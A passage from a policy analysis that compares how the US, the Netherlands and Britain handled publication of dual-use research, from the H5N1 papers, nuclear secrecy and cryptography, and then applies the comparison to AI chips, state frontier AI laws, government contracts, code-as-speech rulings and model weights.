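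Osterholm's letter soon leaked. CIDRAP News, which his research centre publishes, reported his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He said the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and had a stake in the decision. The board also heard from nobody who worked on controlling the virus in the field, he said, although the researchers claimed their findings would help such people. He called the classified security briefing one of the most "useless" he had heard, partly because it ignored scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions. He also warned that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same problem, so the board had "just kicked the can down the road".

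Patterson replied on April 25. She denied that NIH had tried to steer the board towards a "right answer", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She said that NIH had sent members the draft agenda on March 21 and had found no comments from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested other experts to invite. She said officials from the Department of Agriculture and the WHO had been at the meeting to speak about surveillance and control, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough. She also argued that the board's task was to assess the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

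Patterson's answers on the agenda and the guest list are reasonable, but they don't resolve a larger problem. NIH had paid for the research and managed the board, and its director told members that the option they had chosen in November was no longer possible. Many members also depended on NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, though he said he followed his conscience in voting to publish both papers. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, called the idea of revenge against board members "preposterous".

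Osterholm's complaint counts against the usual explanation even if he was only partly right. If officials wanted a way out of their own request, they were not pressing for a restriction that the Constitution or the scientists blocked. His letter entered the record of a Senate hearing on April 26, published as the U.S. Senate's *Biological Security* (2012), but Congress did not respond by giving HHS any power over journals.

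### *Nature* rules out redaction

When it published Kawaoka's paper, *Nature* said it had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors had waited for the NSABB and the WHO but did not consider themselves bound by either. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also said they would not in future consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers.

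This was stronger resistance than the journal had shown in December, but it came after the government had given up, so it cannot explain why the government did so. It does make a similar request less likely to succeed, because *Nature* would either publish a dangerous paper in full or reject it.

By contrast, the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, who had decided to publish the milk paper when he was president of the National Academy of Sciences, supported an international system for sharing findings too dangerous to publish openly. The NSABB also urged the government to build one quickly, because it expected more such findings very soon. Patterson replied to Osterholm that work on a system was continuing, although officials had by then concluded that they could not develop one quickly, if at all.

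The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles. The government already stores restricted information and vets scientists who work with select agents. It would still have to decide who qualified for access and how to punish anyone who passed the details on. It would also need other governments to agree, which would probably be the hardest part.

### What stopped a binding restriction

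The bird flu dispute gives only limited support to the premise that the Constitution and scientists' resistance kept the government from controlling publication. Officials asked for two papers to be redacted, and the journals delayed publication for months and were willing to consider it. The plan failed mainly because the government had no workable way to share the redacted details with only the people who needed them, and because many of its advisers came to see less danger in the papers and more harm in withholding them.

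The First Amendment may still explain why the government began with a request. But HHS also had no statute authorizing it to give an order, and it did not need to give one while the journals were cooperating. The dispute does not show which of these reasons mattered. It would have if *Nature* had refused in December 2011, when the board was unanimous and officials still believed in redaction. Officials would then have had to choose between suing, asking Congress for a new power and letting the paper appear.

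They came close to facing that choice in March. If four of the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper had voted the other way, the board would have advised against publishing it at all. HHS could have passed that advice to *Science*, but it could not have enforced it.

Scientists' resistance is a somewhat better explanation for full publication. Flu researchers at the Geneva meeting pushed for it, and earlier resistance to new procedures may be one reason the government had no system for restricted access. However, the objections Collins raised with the board in March were based largely on foreign laws and the risk of losing access to virus samples.

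A ban on publishing the methods would have run into the same difficulties. Even if the courts had let HHS order both journals to remove them, health officials in Indonesia and vaccine researchers in Europe would still have needed them, and HHS would have had no lawful and secure way to send them quickly. A government not bound by the First Amendment would face the same problem.

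## Rival explanations, tested on other countries and other sciences

The bird flu dispute suggests that something other than the Constitution or scientists' resistance may explain why American rules cover laboratories and grants but not papers. Four rival explanations fit much of the same history but lead to different predictions about other countries and American sciences other than biology.

### Four rivals

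The simplest rival explanation is that each response matched the failure behind the alarm. Harris obtained plague bacteria because a supplier accepted a false order, and the anthrax in the letters came from a laboratory strain. No journal article played a part in either case, so Congress had no reason to regulate journals. This explains the laws of 1996, 2001 and 2002 well, but it poorly explains the responses to alarms that a publication did cause. The poliovirus paper of 2002 led only to a proposed House resolution, and the bird flu papers led to a review of grants.

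Officials may also prefer to regulate what they can count. An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with an inventory, but nobody can check who has read and understood a method. If this explains the US response, governments will control pathogens but not papers, even where their constitutions allow them to restrict publication.

Another explanation is that a national ban on publication may be futile. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that each bird flu team had submitted its paper to a journal outside the country where it did the work. A law on American journals would have covered the Dutch paper but not the one from Wisconsin, and a law on American authors would have covered only the Wisconsin paper. If futility deters governments, small countries should be the least willing to restrict publication, because most research happens elsewhere, and a government that holds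 nearly all the knowledge itself should be the most willing.

The last rival explanation is that HHS used the authority it had. It controlled grants and laboratory registration, but no law gave it power over publishers. This predicts that officials who already have a power that covers manuscripts will use it, even if legislators created it for another purpose. The explanation fits agencies better than legislatures, because Congress gave HHS new powers over pathogens in 1996 and 2002 and could have added one over papers.

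| Explanation | Prediction for other countries | Prediction for other American sciences |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | More control of biology papers where free speech law is weaker | No lasting control of papers by private researchers |
| Scientists' resistance | Less control where scientists organize against it | The same |
| Response matches the shock | Control of papers only after an alarm about information | The same |
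| Governments regulate what they can count | Control of pathogens but not papers | Control of papers only where there is no material to control |
| Futility | Least control of papers in small countries | Control of papers only where the United States is far ahead |
| Authority | Control of papers where an existing power covers them | The same |

### The Dutch export licence

The Netherlands offers the best test because it faced the same alarm at the same time over one of the same papers. Article 7 of the Dutch constitution provides that no one "shall require prior permission to publish thoughts or opinions through the press" (Constitute Project translation, *Netherlands 1814 (rev. 2008)*). This rules out censorship more explicitly than the First Amendment does, but Dutch judges may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution. They can apply the European Convention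 on Human Rights, which protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. The Netherlands and the United States therefore differ mainly in how strongly their courts enforce the freedom to publish.

The Dutch government relied on a 2009 European Union regulation that requires a licence to export listed goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Emailing technical data to someone outside the European Union counts as an export under the regulation. Its list of pathogens comes from the Australia Group, a set of countries, including the United States, that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological technology. In 2002 the group decided that members should also control transfers of knowledge. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark 2017), no European government had previously required scientists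 to get a permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

On March 8, 2012, Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licences, explained the policy to members of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). Bleker said that H5N1 and the technology for modifying it were on the list, so Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam would need a licence to publish in the American journal *Science*. His provisional view was that publishing in Dutch and other European journals would also require a licence, because anyone in the world could read them. He admitted that opinions differed on this, and said he had discussed it with his German and British counterparts. He would weigh security, the risk of the information reaching the wrong people, public health and the scientific value of free expression when deciding on a licence.

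Henk Jan Ormel, a Christian Democrat, wanted more oversight of such research but was sceptical. If any publication counted as an export, he said, a scientist would need a licence to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. He added that Fouchier had already described some of the work at a conference. Bleker replied that the government could not stop every kind of scientific publication through export law. This case was different only because the virus was on the list. Ormel noted that new viruses scientists might design would not be on it.

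In mid-April, Fouchier said he would send his revised paper to *Science* without a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After a closed meeting in The Hague between officials, scientists and security experts, he applied for a permit under protest, and Bleker granted it on April 27.

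This was a prior restraint in the American sense, even though it ended in permission. It bound the author rather than the journal, so it didn't matter that *Science* was in another country. An American rule could likewise bind a scientist in Wisconsin who submitted to a British journal. Foreign journals therefore make a publication control incomplete, but a country can still restrict what its own scientists publish in them.

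### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, objected to the permit requirement. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to court. The European regulation exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. He argued that the methods were already well known and that the team had only wanted to understand how flu spreads between mammals.

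In September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland ruled for the government. It reasoned that preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the regulation, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. The court found that the study went beyond known methods because it selected and described the particular genetic changes needed, and it took *Science*'s interest in the paper as a sign that the work was new. It also found that the research was not basic, because making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal. It added that individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, since that would undermine the government's duty under a United Nations resolution to stop the spread of biological weapons.

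A court of appeal in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether flu research was basic. Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the case. The Dutch government told parliament that the licensing system survived (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015), but no appeal court had approved its use against a scientific paper.

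The district court required Fouchier to show that he fell within a narrow exemption. American courts usually put the burden on the government, which in the Pentagon Papers case had to overcome a heavy presumption against restraint. This difference is the best foreign evidence that constitutional law matters.

The two countries' export rules differ in a similar way, although their pathogen lists have a common source. Suppose the microbiologist studying the farm animal virus worked in Utrecht, and the virus was on the European list. Dutch officials would ask whether the research had a practical aim. Testing whether the virus can escape a vaccine probably does, so planning to publish the paper would trigger a licence requirement. In the United States, the fundamental research exclusion can cover applied work like this, and planning to publish helps free the results from control.

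Scientists had lobbied for the exclusion in American export law, and Justice Department lawyers had objected to licensing ordinary scientific speech. The two causes in the usual explanation therefore probably helped keep that law from becoming a tool officials could use against a bird flu paper, although the exclusion did not come from the First Amendment.

### A manuscript under licence and laboratories without a register

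The Dutch case also supports the explanation from authority. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but lacked the legal tools, and export control was their only means of assessing its risks. They applied this power, which was intended for shipments of dangerous goods, to a text instead of asking parliament for a censorship law.

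Dutch authorities had little power over the pathogens themselves. In September 2012, months after the paper appeared, ministers admitted in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that they had no complete list of the places that held risky pathogens. Institutions had no legal duty to report such work regularly to one central body, and almost none to protect it against theft or deliberate misuse. The national public health institute was compiling a list, but relied on voluntary cooperation. The Netherlands could therefore require a licence for a manuscript before it had a full register of laboratories.

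This is the reverse of the American pattern and is strong evidence against the idea that governments always start with what they can count. It fits somewhat better with the idea that a response matches the shock. The Dutch had not had an anthrax attack, and another letter to the Tweede Kamer noted that American law on such laboratories went further partly because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Yet the Dutch government's reform plans after the bird flu dispute were mostly about laboratory security. Only one of the five weaknesses it listed mentioned publication, and that was the lack of any policy for handling dual-use research at each stage, from application to publication.

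American money partly filled the gap. Because NIH paid for Fouchier's work, his laboratory had to satisfy American security rules, and CDC inspectors visited it in 2011 and 2012. In 2015 the Dutch health minister compared the weighing of interests behind an export licence to what American officials were by then doing before they awarded funding. The US government used its power to decide whether to pay for an experiment in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government used its power to decide whether the results left the country.

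The futility explanation wrongly predicts that small countries will be the least likely to restrict publication. The Netherlands demanded a licence for a flu paper even though Dutch scientists produce a small share of the world's flu research and a similar paper from Wisconsin was already on its way to *Nature*.

But the Dutch decision was not independent of the American one. When Bleker granted the permit, he cited the NSABB's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. Nobody knows whether he would have refused the permit if the US government had still wanted the methods removed. The Dutch government had used its power to delay a paper and make its author apply for a permit, but not to suppress the paper.

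Enemark thinks the choice between refusing a licence and allowing full publication is too crude, and proposes a permit to send findings to named scientists who need them. The Dutch government had already done something similar for the World Health Organization's meeting in Geneva. Its licence covered 19 people identified by name and position, and required them to return the information at the end and a Dutch official to be in the room. This was workable for a two-day meeting in one building, but would be much harder to run for every laboratory tracking bird flu. The same problem ended the American plan for redaction.

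### Britain's controls on pathogens and papers

British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament on constitutional grounds, so Parliament was freer than Congress to control scientific papers. It did not do so when it regulated pathogens in December 2001. This is some evidence against the view that the First Amendment was the main reason Congress left papers alone after the anthrax letters.

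Part 7 of Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* closely resembles the American laws of 2001 and 2002. Laboratory managers must tell the government which listed pathogens and toxins they hold, and must meet any reasonable security requirements the police set. They must also give the police details of people with access if asked, and a minister can ban a named person from the laboratory. Failing to notify the government is a crime, according to guidance from ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism service. These duties cover holding, guarding and disposing of pathogens but don't restrict what people write about them.

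Britain had suffered no anthrax attack and was responding to events abroad, but its lawmakers chose the same type of control as Congress. The most likely reasons are that people in both countries were alarmed about access to pathogens, and that inspectors can find pathogens.

The next part of the same Act, on nuclear security, does restrict information. It criminalizes disclosures that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. It also lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment. Parliament therefore had no general objection to restricting dangerous information, but it did so for nuclear technology, where secrecy was long established, and not for biology.

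The following year British scientists fought a wider power, in a government bill on export control. Academics, peers and campaigners quoted by Moore in *Nanny state seeks new manacles* said the bill would let ministers veto the publication of research. They also feared controls on university teaching and licences for foreign graduate students. Under the section of the resulting *Export Control Act 2002* called "Protection of certain freedoms", ministers may not restrict ordinary scientific communication, or the act of making information public, unless the restriction is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)".

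British scientists were therefore able to resist a publication control without a First Amendment. They won less than their American colleagues did, because the Act lets the minister decide what is necessary. In August 2024 the government updated its guidance to say that authors need an export licence to send controlled research abroad for peer review (WorldECR, 2024). The requirement ends once the work is published. American rules exempt manuscripts sent abroad for peer review.

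The guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, exempts basic research only if its sole purpose is to gain new knowledge. The European regulation requires only that this be the principal purpose. A British version of the microbiologist's vaccine study would have little chance of qualifying. But most biology involves no listed pathogen, and Britain has no body that reviews biology papers in general.

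Two European countries are a small sample, and both had adopted the same export list. Their experience suggests that where speech has weaker protection, a government can extend export controls to a few manuscripts, but not that it will go on to require a licence to publish biology in general.

### Nuclear physics after 1945

The other way to test the usual explanation is to look at a different science under the same American Constitution. In 1946 Congress did restrict scientific publication, through the Atomic Energy Act. The Act's "restricted data" included data on weapons, on producing the material that fuels them, and on using that material to generate power. A new Atomic Energy Commission decided what to release. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face life in prison or death.

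The Commission used this authority against the press. In 1950 it objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped the presses and cut several passages, and an official supervised the destruction of 3,000 copies already printed. The publisher protested but did not go to court.

The Act counts against the theory that governments regulate materials because they can count them. Enriched uranium was among the easiest materials to control, because only a few enormous plants could then produce it. The Act also made the government the owner of all such material in the country, yet Congress still restricted the data. Evidently, being able to control a material does not satisfy lawmakers who think the knowledge is dangerous too.

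Nuclear physics differed from biology in who held the knowledge. Nearly all of it came from a wartime project that the government had paid for and run in secret. The scientists had worked under security rules for years, so Congress was extending an existing system of secrecy into peacetime. By 2001, biologists in universities, companies and hospitals all over the world had been publishing on pathogens for more than a century, and a similar law would have had to take away a freedom they already used.

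Secrecy also seemed likely to work in 1946, because no other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one three years later, helped by spies. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules on civilian nuclear power but kept the restrictions on weapons data. Those restrictions have outlasted both the American monopoly and the government's sole ownership of nuclear material, so a publication control can survive after the conditions that made it possible have ended.

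The law also followed an alarm about information. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information. While Congress was considering the bill in early 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. In the final Act, that section was on the "control" of information. This supports the explanation that responses match shocks, because both the alarm and the response concerned knowledge.

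Physicists organized and lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, but they had much less success in reducing secrecy.

The comparison does not hold the law fully constant. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, the Supreme Court had decided *Near v. Minnesota* but not the Pentagon Papers case, and First Amendment protection was generally weaker. In 1951 the Court upheld prison sentences for Communist Party leaders convicted of conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. A law like the Atomic Energy Act would have faced much harder constitutional questions if Congress had first passed it in 2002. Still, a trial judge enforced the Act against *The Progressive* in 1979, so modern doctrine had not made it unenforceable.

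### Cryptography in the late 1970s

Cryptography was once almost as closed as nuclear weapons research. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, employed most of the country's experts. That changed in the mid-1970s, when researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented new ways to encrypt messages and published them. Banks and computer companies also wanted good encryption. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break.

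Officials had no physical material to control, because an encryption method is mathematics that a reader can program on an ordinary computer. If governments restrict publication when they have nothing else to control, they should have done so here, and they tried in several ways. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences and journals might be breaking the arms export rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months after protests. Two years later the NSA offered to fund part of a research proposal by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of one of the new encryption methods. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would restrict publication.

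The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for a dialogue with researchers, and the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and officials to discuss the problem. The NSA had raised the possibility of a law requiring review before publication. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system, in which researchers could send papers to the NSA and were free to ignore its advice. Davida opposed even a voluntary system. Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

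This is the clearest case in which the causes named in the usual explanation had an effect. The NSA had a strong interest in secrecy, knew exactly which papers worried it, and had considered compulsion. But Justice Department lawyers had already objected to the existing licensing rules, and the researchers were organized and stubborn, so the government settled for requests.

But restricting publication was also becoming more futile. The main ideas were already in print, foreign mathematicians could develop them, and businesses had a use for them. Most of the researchers had never held a security clearance, so the government had no promise of secrecy to enforce against them. Any of these facts could have led the NSA to accept a voluntary system even if its lawyers had been more confident.

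Biology after 2001 resembled cryptography far more than nuclear physics. It had private researchers, a habit of publishing and an international readership, and it too ended up with voluntary review. One important difference was that no agency with the NSA's motives was in charge. HHS exists to prevent and treat disease, and NIH pays for research so that other people can use the results. Even when HHS asked for the bird flu papers to be redacted, it promised to send the details to scientists who needed them. The NSA had no similar wish to share code-making methods with foreign laboratories. The government may therefore have continued to lack authority over journals partly because the officials closest to biology did not much want it.

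### Ranking the causes

The comparisons best support the explanation from authority, at least for agency decisions. The Dutch used export law because it covered H5N1 technology, and the Atomic Energy Commission could confront a magazine because Congress had given it control over data. HHS had only grants and a register of laboratories, and used those. Evans and colleagues report that, as late as 2016, the NSABB described attempts to limit unclassified results to people who needed them as "to date unsuccessful".

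The next most important cause, and a better version of the futility argument, is who holds the knowledge when the alarm is raised. Governments sometimes restrict a paper even when foreign journals could publish it, as the Dutch did. They seem much less willing to create a general system of secrecy for a science that private researchers already practise openly in many countries. This distinguishes nuclear physics from cryptography and biology. Britain, which has no First Amendment, drew the same line between nuclear technology and pathogens in its 2001 Act.

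The First Amendment and scientists' resistance together rank third among the explanations. They help explain why American export rules exempt papers that European rules may cover, and why the NSA had to settle for voluntary review. They are probably not needed to explain why Congress passed no publication mandate for biology, since Parliament passed none either. But they made such a law, already unlikely, even less likely, and they kept officials from using existing powers to impose a mandate.

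The idea that each response matched its shock explains the American and British laws on pathogens well, along with the secrecy rules of 1946. It ranks lower because it cannot explain why an alarm about two papers led the US government to review its grants. The preference for things that can be counted ranks last as an explanation of why governments did not regulate papers. It explains why they like to regulate vials, but the Atomic Energy Act shows that they can regulate materials and information together.

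The order of the middle three explanations is uncertain. Laboratory controls followed the anthrax letters, as we would expect whether governments match their response to the shock or regulate vials because they can be counted, so those laws don't favor either explanation. Constitutional doubts and scientists' resistance are just as hard to separate, because scientists used free speech arguments in their lobbying and officials heard both at once. Private ownership of knowledge also strengthens every other obstacle. It makes a ban easier to evade, gives more people a reason to fight it, and makes the speakers private parties, whose speech American courts protect most.

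A better test would be a case in which an American agency had a workable system for restricting biology papers, wanted to make it compulsory, and asked its lawyers whether it could. The State Department received legal advice of this kind about cryptography. In biology, the government dropped its request over the bird flu papers before anyone had to ask whether it could legally compel compliance.

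## What in AI corresponds to pathogens, laboratories, grants and papers

Whether the American pattern would repeat in AI depends partly on whether AI has anything like vials, registered laboratories and grants. Suppose a colleague of the microbiologist starts a company and trains an AI model to predict which mutations would let the farm animal virus escape its vaccine. The company rents chips in a data centre with investors' money. It ends up with a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and writes a paper on how the model works. Officials could try to control the chips, the money, the weights or the paper, but some of these match their counterparts in biology much more closely than others.

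| Biology | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Advanced chips and model weights | Chips have many harmless uses, and anyone who has the weights can copy them |
| Registered laboratories | Large developers covered by state laws | No official vets the staff or approves the work |
| Federal grants | Government contracts | Leading developers have other customers and investors |
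| Papers | Papers, computer code and perhaps weights | Code and weights can make a computer do something |

### Chips and data centres

Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules for the Commerce Department. Inspectors can count chips as they count vials of a pathogen. Chips are easier to control in one way, because someone who steals a few bacteria can grow more, while a stolen chip can't be used to produce others, and only a handful of factories make the best ones.

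Chips are also a poor match for pathogens because the same chips can train a weapons model or a translation service, while plague bacteria are dangerous whoever holds them. A rule on chips therefore has to consider who will use them and how many each user will have.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It repeated this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 1996 law on shipping pathogens had a similar gap.

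A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes part of the gap. Renting computing power still doesn't require a licence, but an exporter needs one to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means at least 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing a chip can do. A chip that scores 4,800 falls into the most tightly controlled group, and 2,500 such chips, or fewer faster ones, reach the threshold.

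If a data centre operator in Japan orders 5,000 of these chips and plans to rent most of them to a Chinese company, a supplier who knows this needs a licence. The operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work across several linked data centres, because their capacity counts together. The rule also covers a later switch from Japanese customers to Chinese ones, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past arrangements are contestable.

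The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. Congress did something similar in 2002, when it extended the pathogen rules from transfer to possession and use. Early signs suggest the chip rule will matter. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely.

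However, the chip rule is an export control, so it doesn't require an American company to register the chips it uses in the United States, whereas every American laboratory with a listed pathogen must register. The rule would also miss the company with the virus model, because that company probably needs far fewer than 2,500 chips.

### Registering developers

Three state laws are the nearest equivalents to laboratory registration. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

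| Law | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Register, publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will identify and limit the most serious dangers from its models. New York has already opened its register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

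These laws include reporting duties like those in the select agent program, but little of its control over people and work. A laboratory must send the FBI the names of everyone who will handle a listed pathogen, and must get approval before it changes its research aims or uses new rooms. Under these laws, an AI developer can hire anyone and start training a model without state approval. Illinois's audits will come closest to an inspection, although the auditors won't work for the government.

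The penalties for AI developers are also weaker. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, twice the maximum civil fine for a university that mishandles select agents. But the law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A university that breaks the select agent rules can also lose its registration, which it needs to work with those agents.

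The select agent rules apply to anyone who holds a listed pathogen, including a graduate student with an old sample in the freezer. New York's threshold depends on company size, which helps identify who can afford to train the largest models but is a poor guide to who has a dangerous one. The start-up with the virus model would fall far below the threshold, as would someone who downloaded another company's weights and removed the safeguards.

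Unlike laboratory registration, the state laws also raise a free speech problem, because they require companies to publish statements about themselves. xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. But he cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to the Institute for Law & AI, and xAI appealed.

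If xAI wins, the duty to publish a safety framework will be easier to challenge. A duty to report incidents confidentially should be less vulnerable, because it resembles a laboratory's duty to report a missing vial, which gives officials a fact they need without making anyone address the public.

### Contracts instead of grants

Federal grants pay for much of the biology done at American universities, so conditions on those grants affect most university biologists. Frontier AI developers pay for their work mainly with revenue and investors' money. If the government refused to fund the training of some type of model, as it now refuses to fund dangerous gain-of-function research, universities would have to stop but the leading companies could continue.

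The government also buys AI models, and could set terms in its contracts. An agency might buy only models that had passed certain safety tests. A developer that wanted the contract would probably test the model it sold to everyone, since maintaining a separate one for the government is expensive. The contract could therefore extend safety testing to models used well beyond the agency, without a new law.

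A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, showed the limits of this approach. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is more serious than losing a contract because it can also stop other defence contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work.

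In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

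Both rulings could survive because the two designations rest on different statutes. But the rulings give agencies opposite signals about how far they can go against a supplier that disagrees with them. The California ruling resembles the 2025 decision in favour of Harvard, in which a judge found that the government had used research funding to punish the university's speech. The appeals court ruling gives the government more room to act when it can describe the supplier's own conduct as a danger.

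The dispute also shows that contract terms do not necessarily make AI safer. The developer wanted to limit how the customer used the model, and the customer used its purchasing power to resist. A health agency might demand tests for biological risks, while a military agency might care more about having no restrictions. Anthropic also fought the government in court instead of giving in, which would be much harder for a university that depended on federal grants. A company that never sells to the government, or that gives its models away, has even less reason to accept the government's terms.

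### From papers to computer code

A paper on how to train a model has the same constitutional protection as any other scientific paper. A rule requiring a start-up to get a licence before publishing such a paper would face the heavy presumption against prior restraint. Computer code is a harder case because people can read it and computers can run it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and an academic paper describing it. The State Department refused to let him share either. A trial court ruled that both were speech, and it extended protection even to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. An appeals court issued a decision in the case in 1999 but later withdrew it.

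The appeals judges were more cautious. They protected source code, which programmers write and read, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly declined to decide whether object code was protected. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other judges have often cited it, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

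*Junger v. Daley* (2000) arose when Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

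In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court applied that kind of reasoning and ruled against the speaker. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. They reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed, so the government had to meet only the easier test of intermediate scrutiny. Unlike the order in the hydrogen bomb case, this one survived an appeal.

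The summary "code is speech" therefore overstates these cases. Rozenshtein reads them more narrowly, to mean that code can be speech but a court still has to ask whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does.

### The printable gun ruling

In February 2026, a federal appeals court made that question harder for people who publish code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, offers files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company argued that the law restricted its speech.

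In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the appeals court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". It dismissed the case without deciding whether any particular file was speech, because Defense Distributed had described a mixture of files, including printer-ready designs and plain text about gun laws, without explaining which were which or how people used them to communicate. A lower court had invited the company to supply these facts, and it had declined.

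The Third Circuit ruled against Defense Distributed because of what the company's complaint left out, as The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains. This reading is more accurate than that of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, which presents the ruling as a broad victory for gun regulation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling even improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show it is expressive enough.

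Courts disagree about when to consider what code does. In Junger's and Corley's cases, the judges first accepted that the code was speech and then considered its function. Under the 2026 ruling, code that only performs a function does not count as speech, so the government doesn't have to justify restricting it under the First Amendment. The appeals court refused in April to rehear that case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

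In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (Defense Distributed 2026). In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026). If the Court takes the case, its ruling will probably affect AI more than guns.

### Why weights are the hard case

A developer can guard its weights much as a laboratory guards a virus, by keeping them on a few secure computers, limiting who has access, and logging who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security assessed in 2025 that companies closely guarded the weights of their most advanced closed models. Officials could require such precautions, as they require laboratories to lock their freezers, without restricting anything a company wanted to publish.

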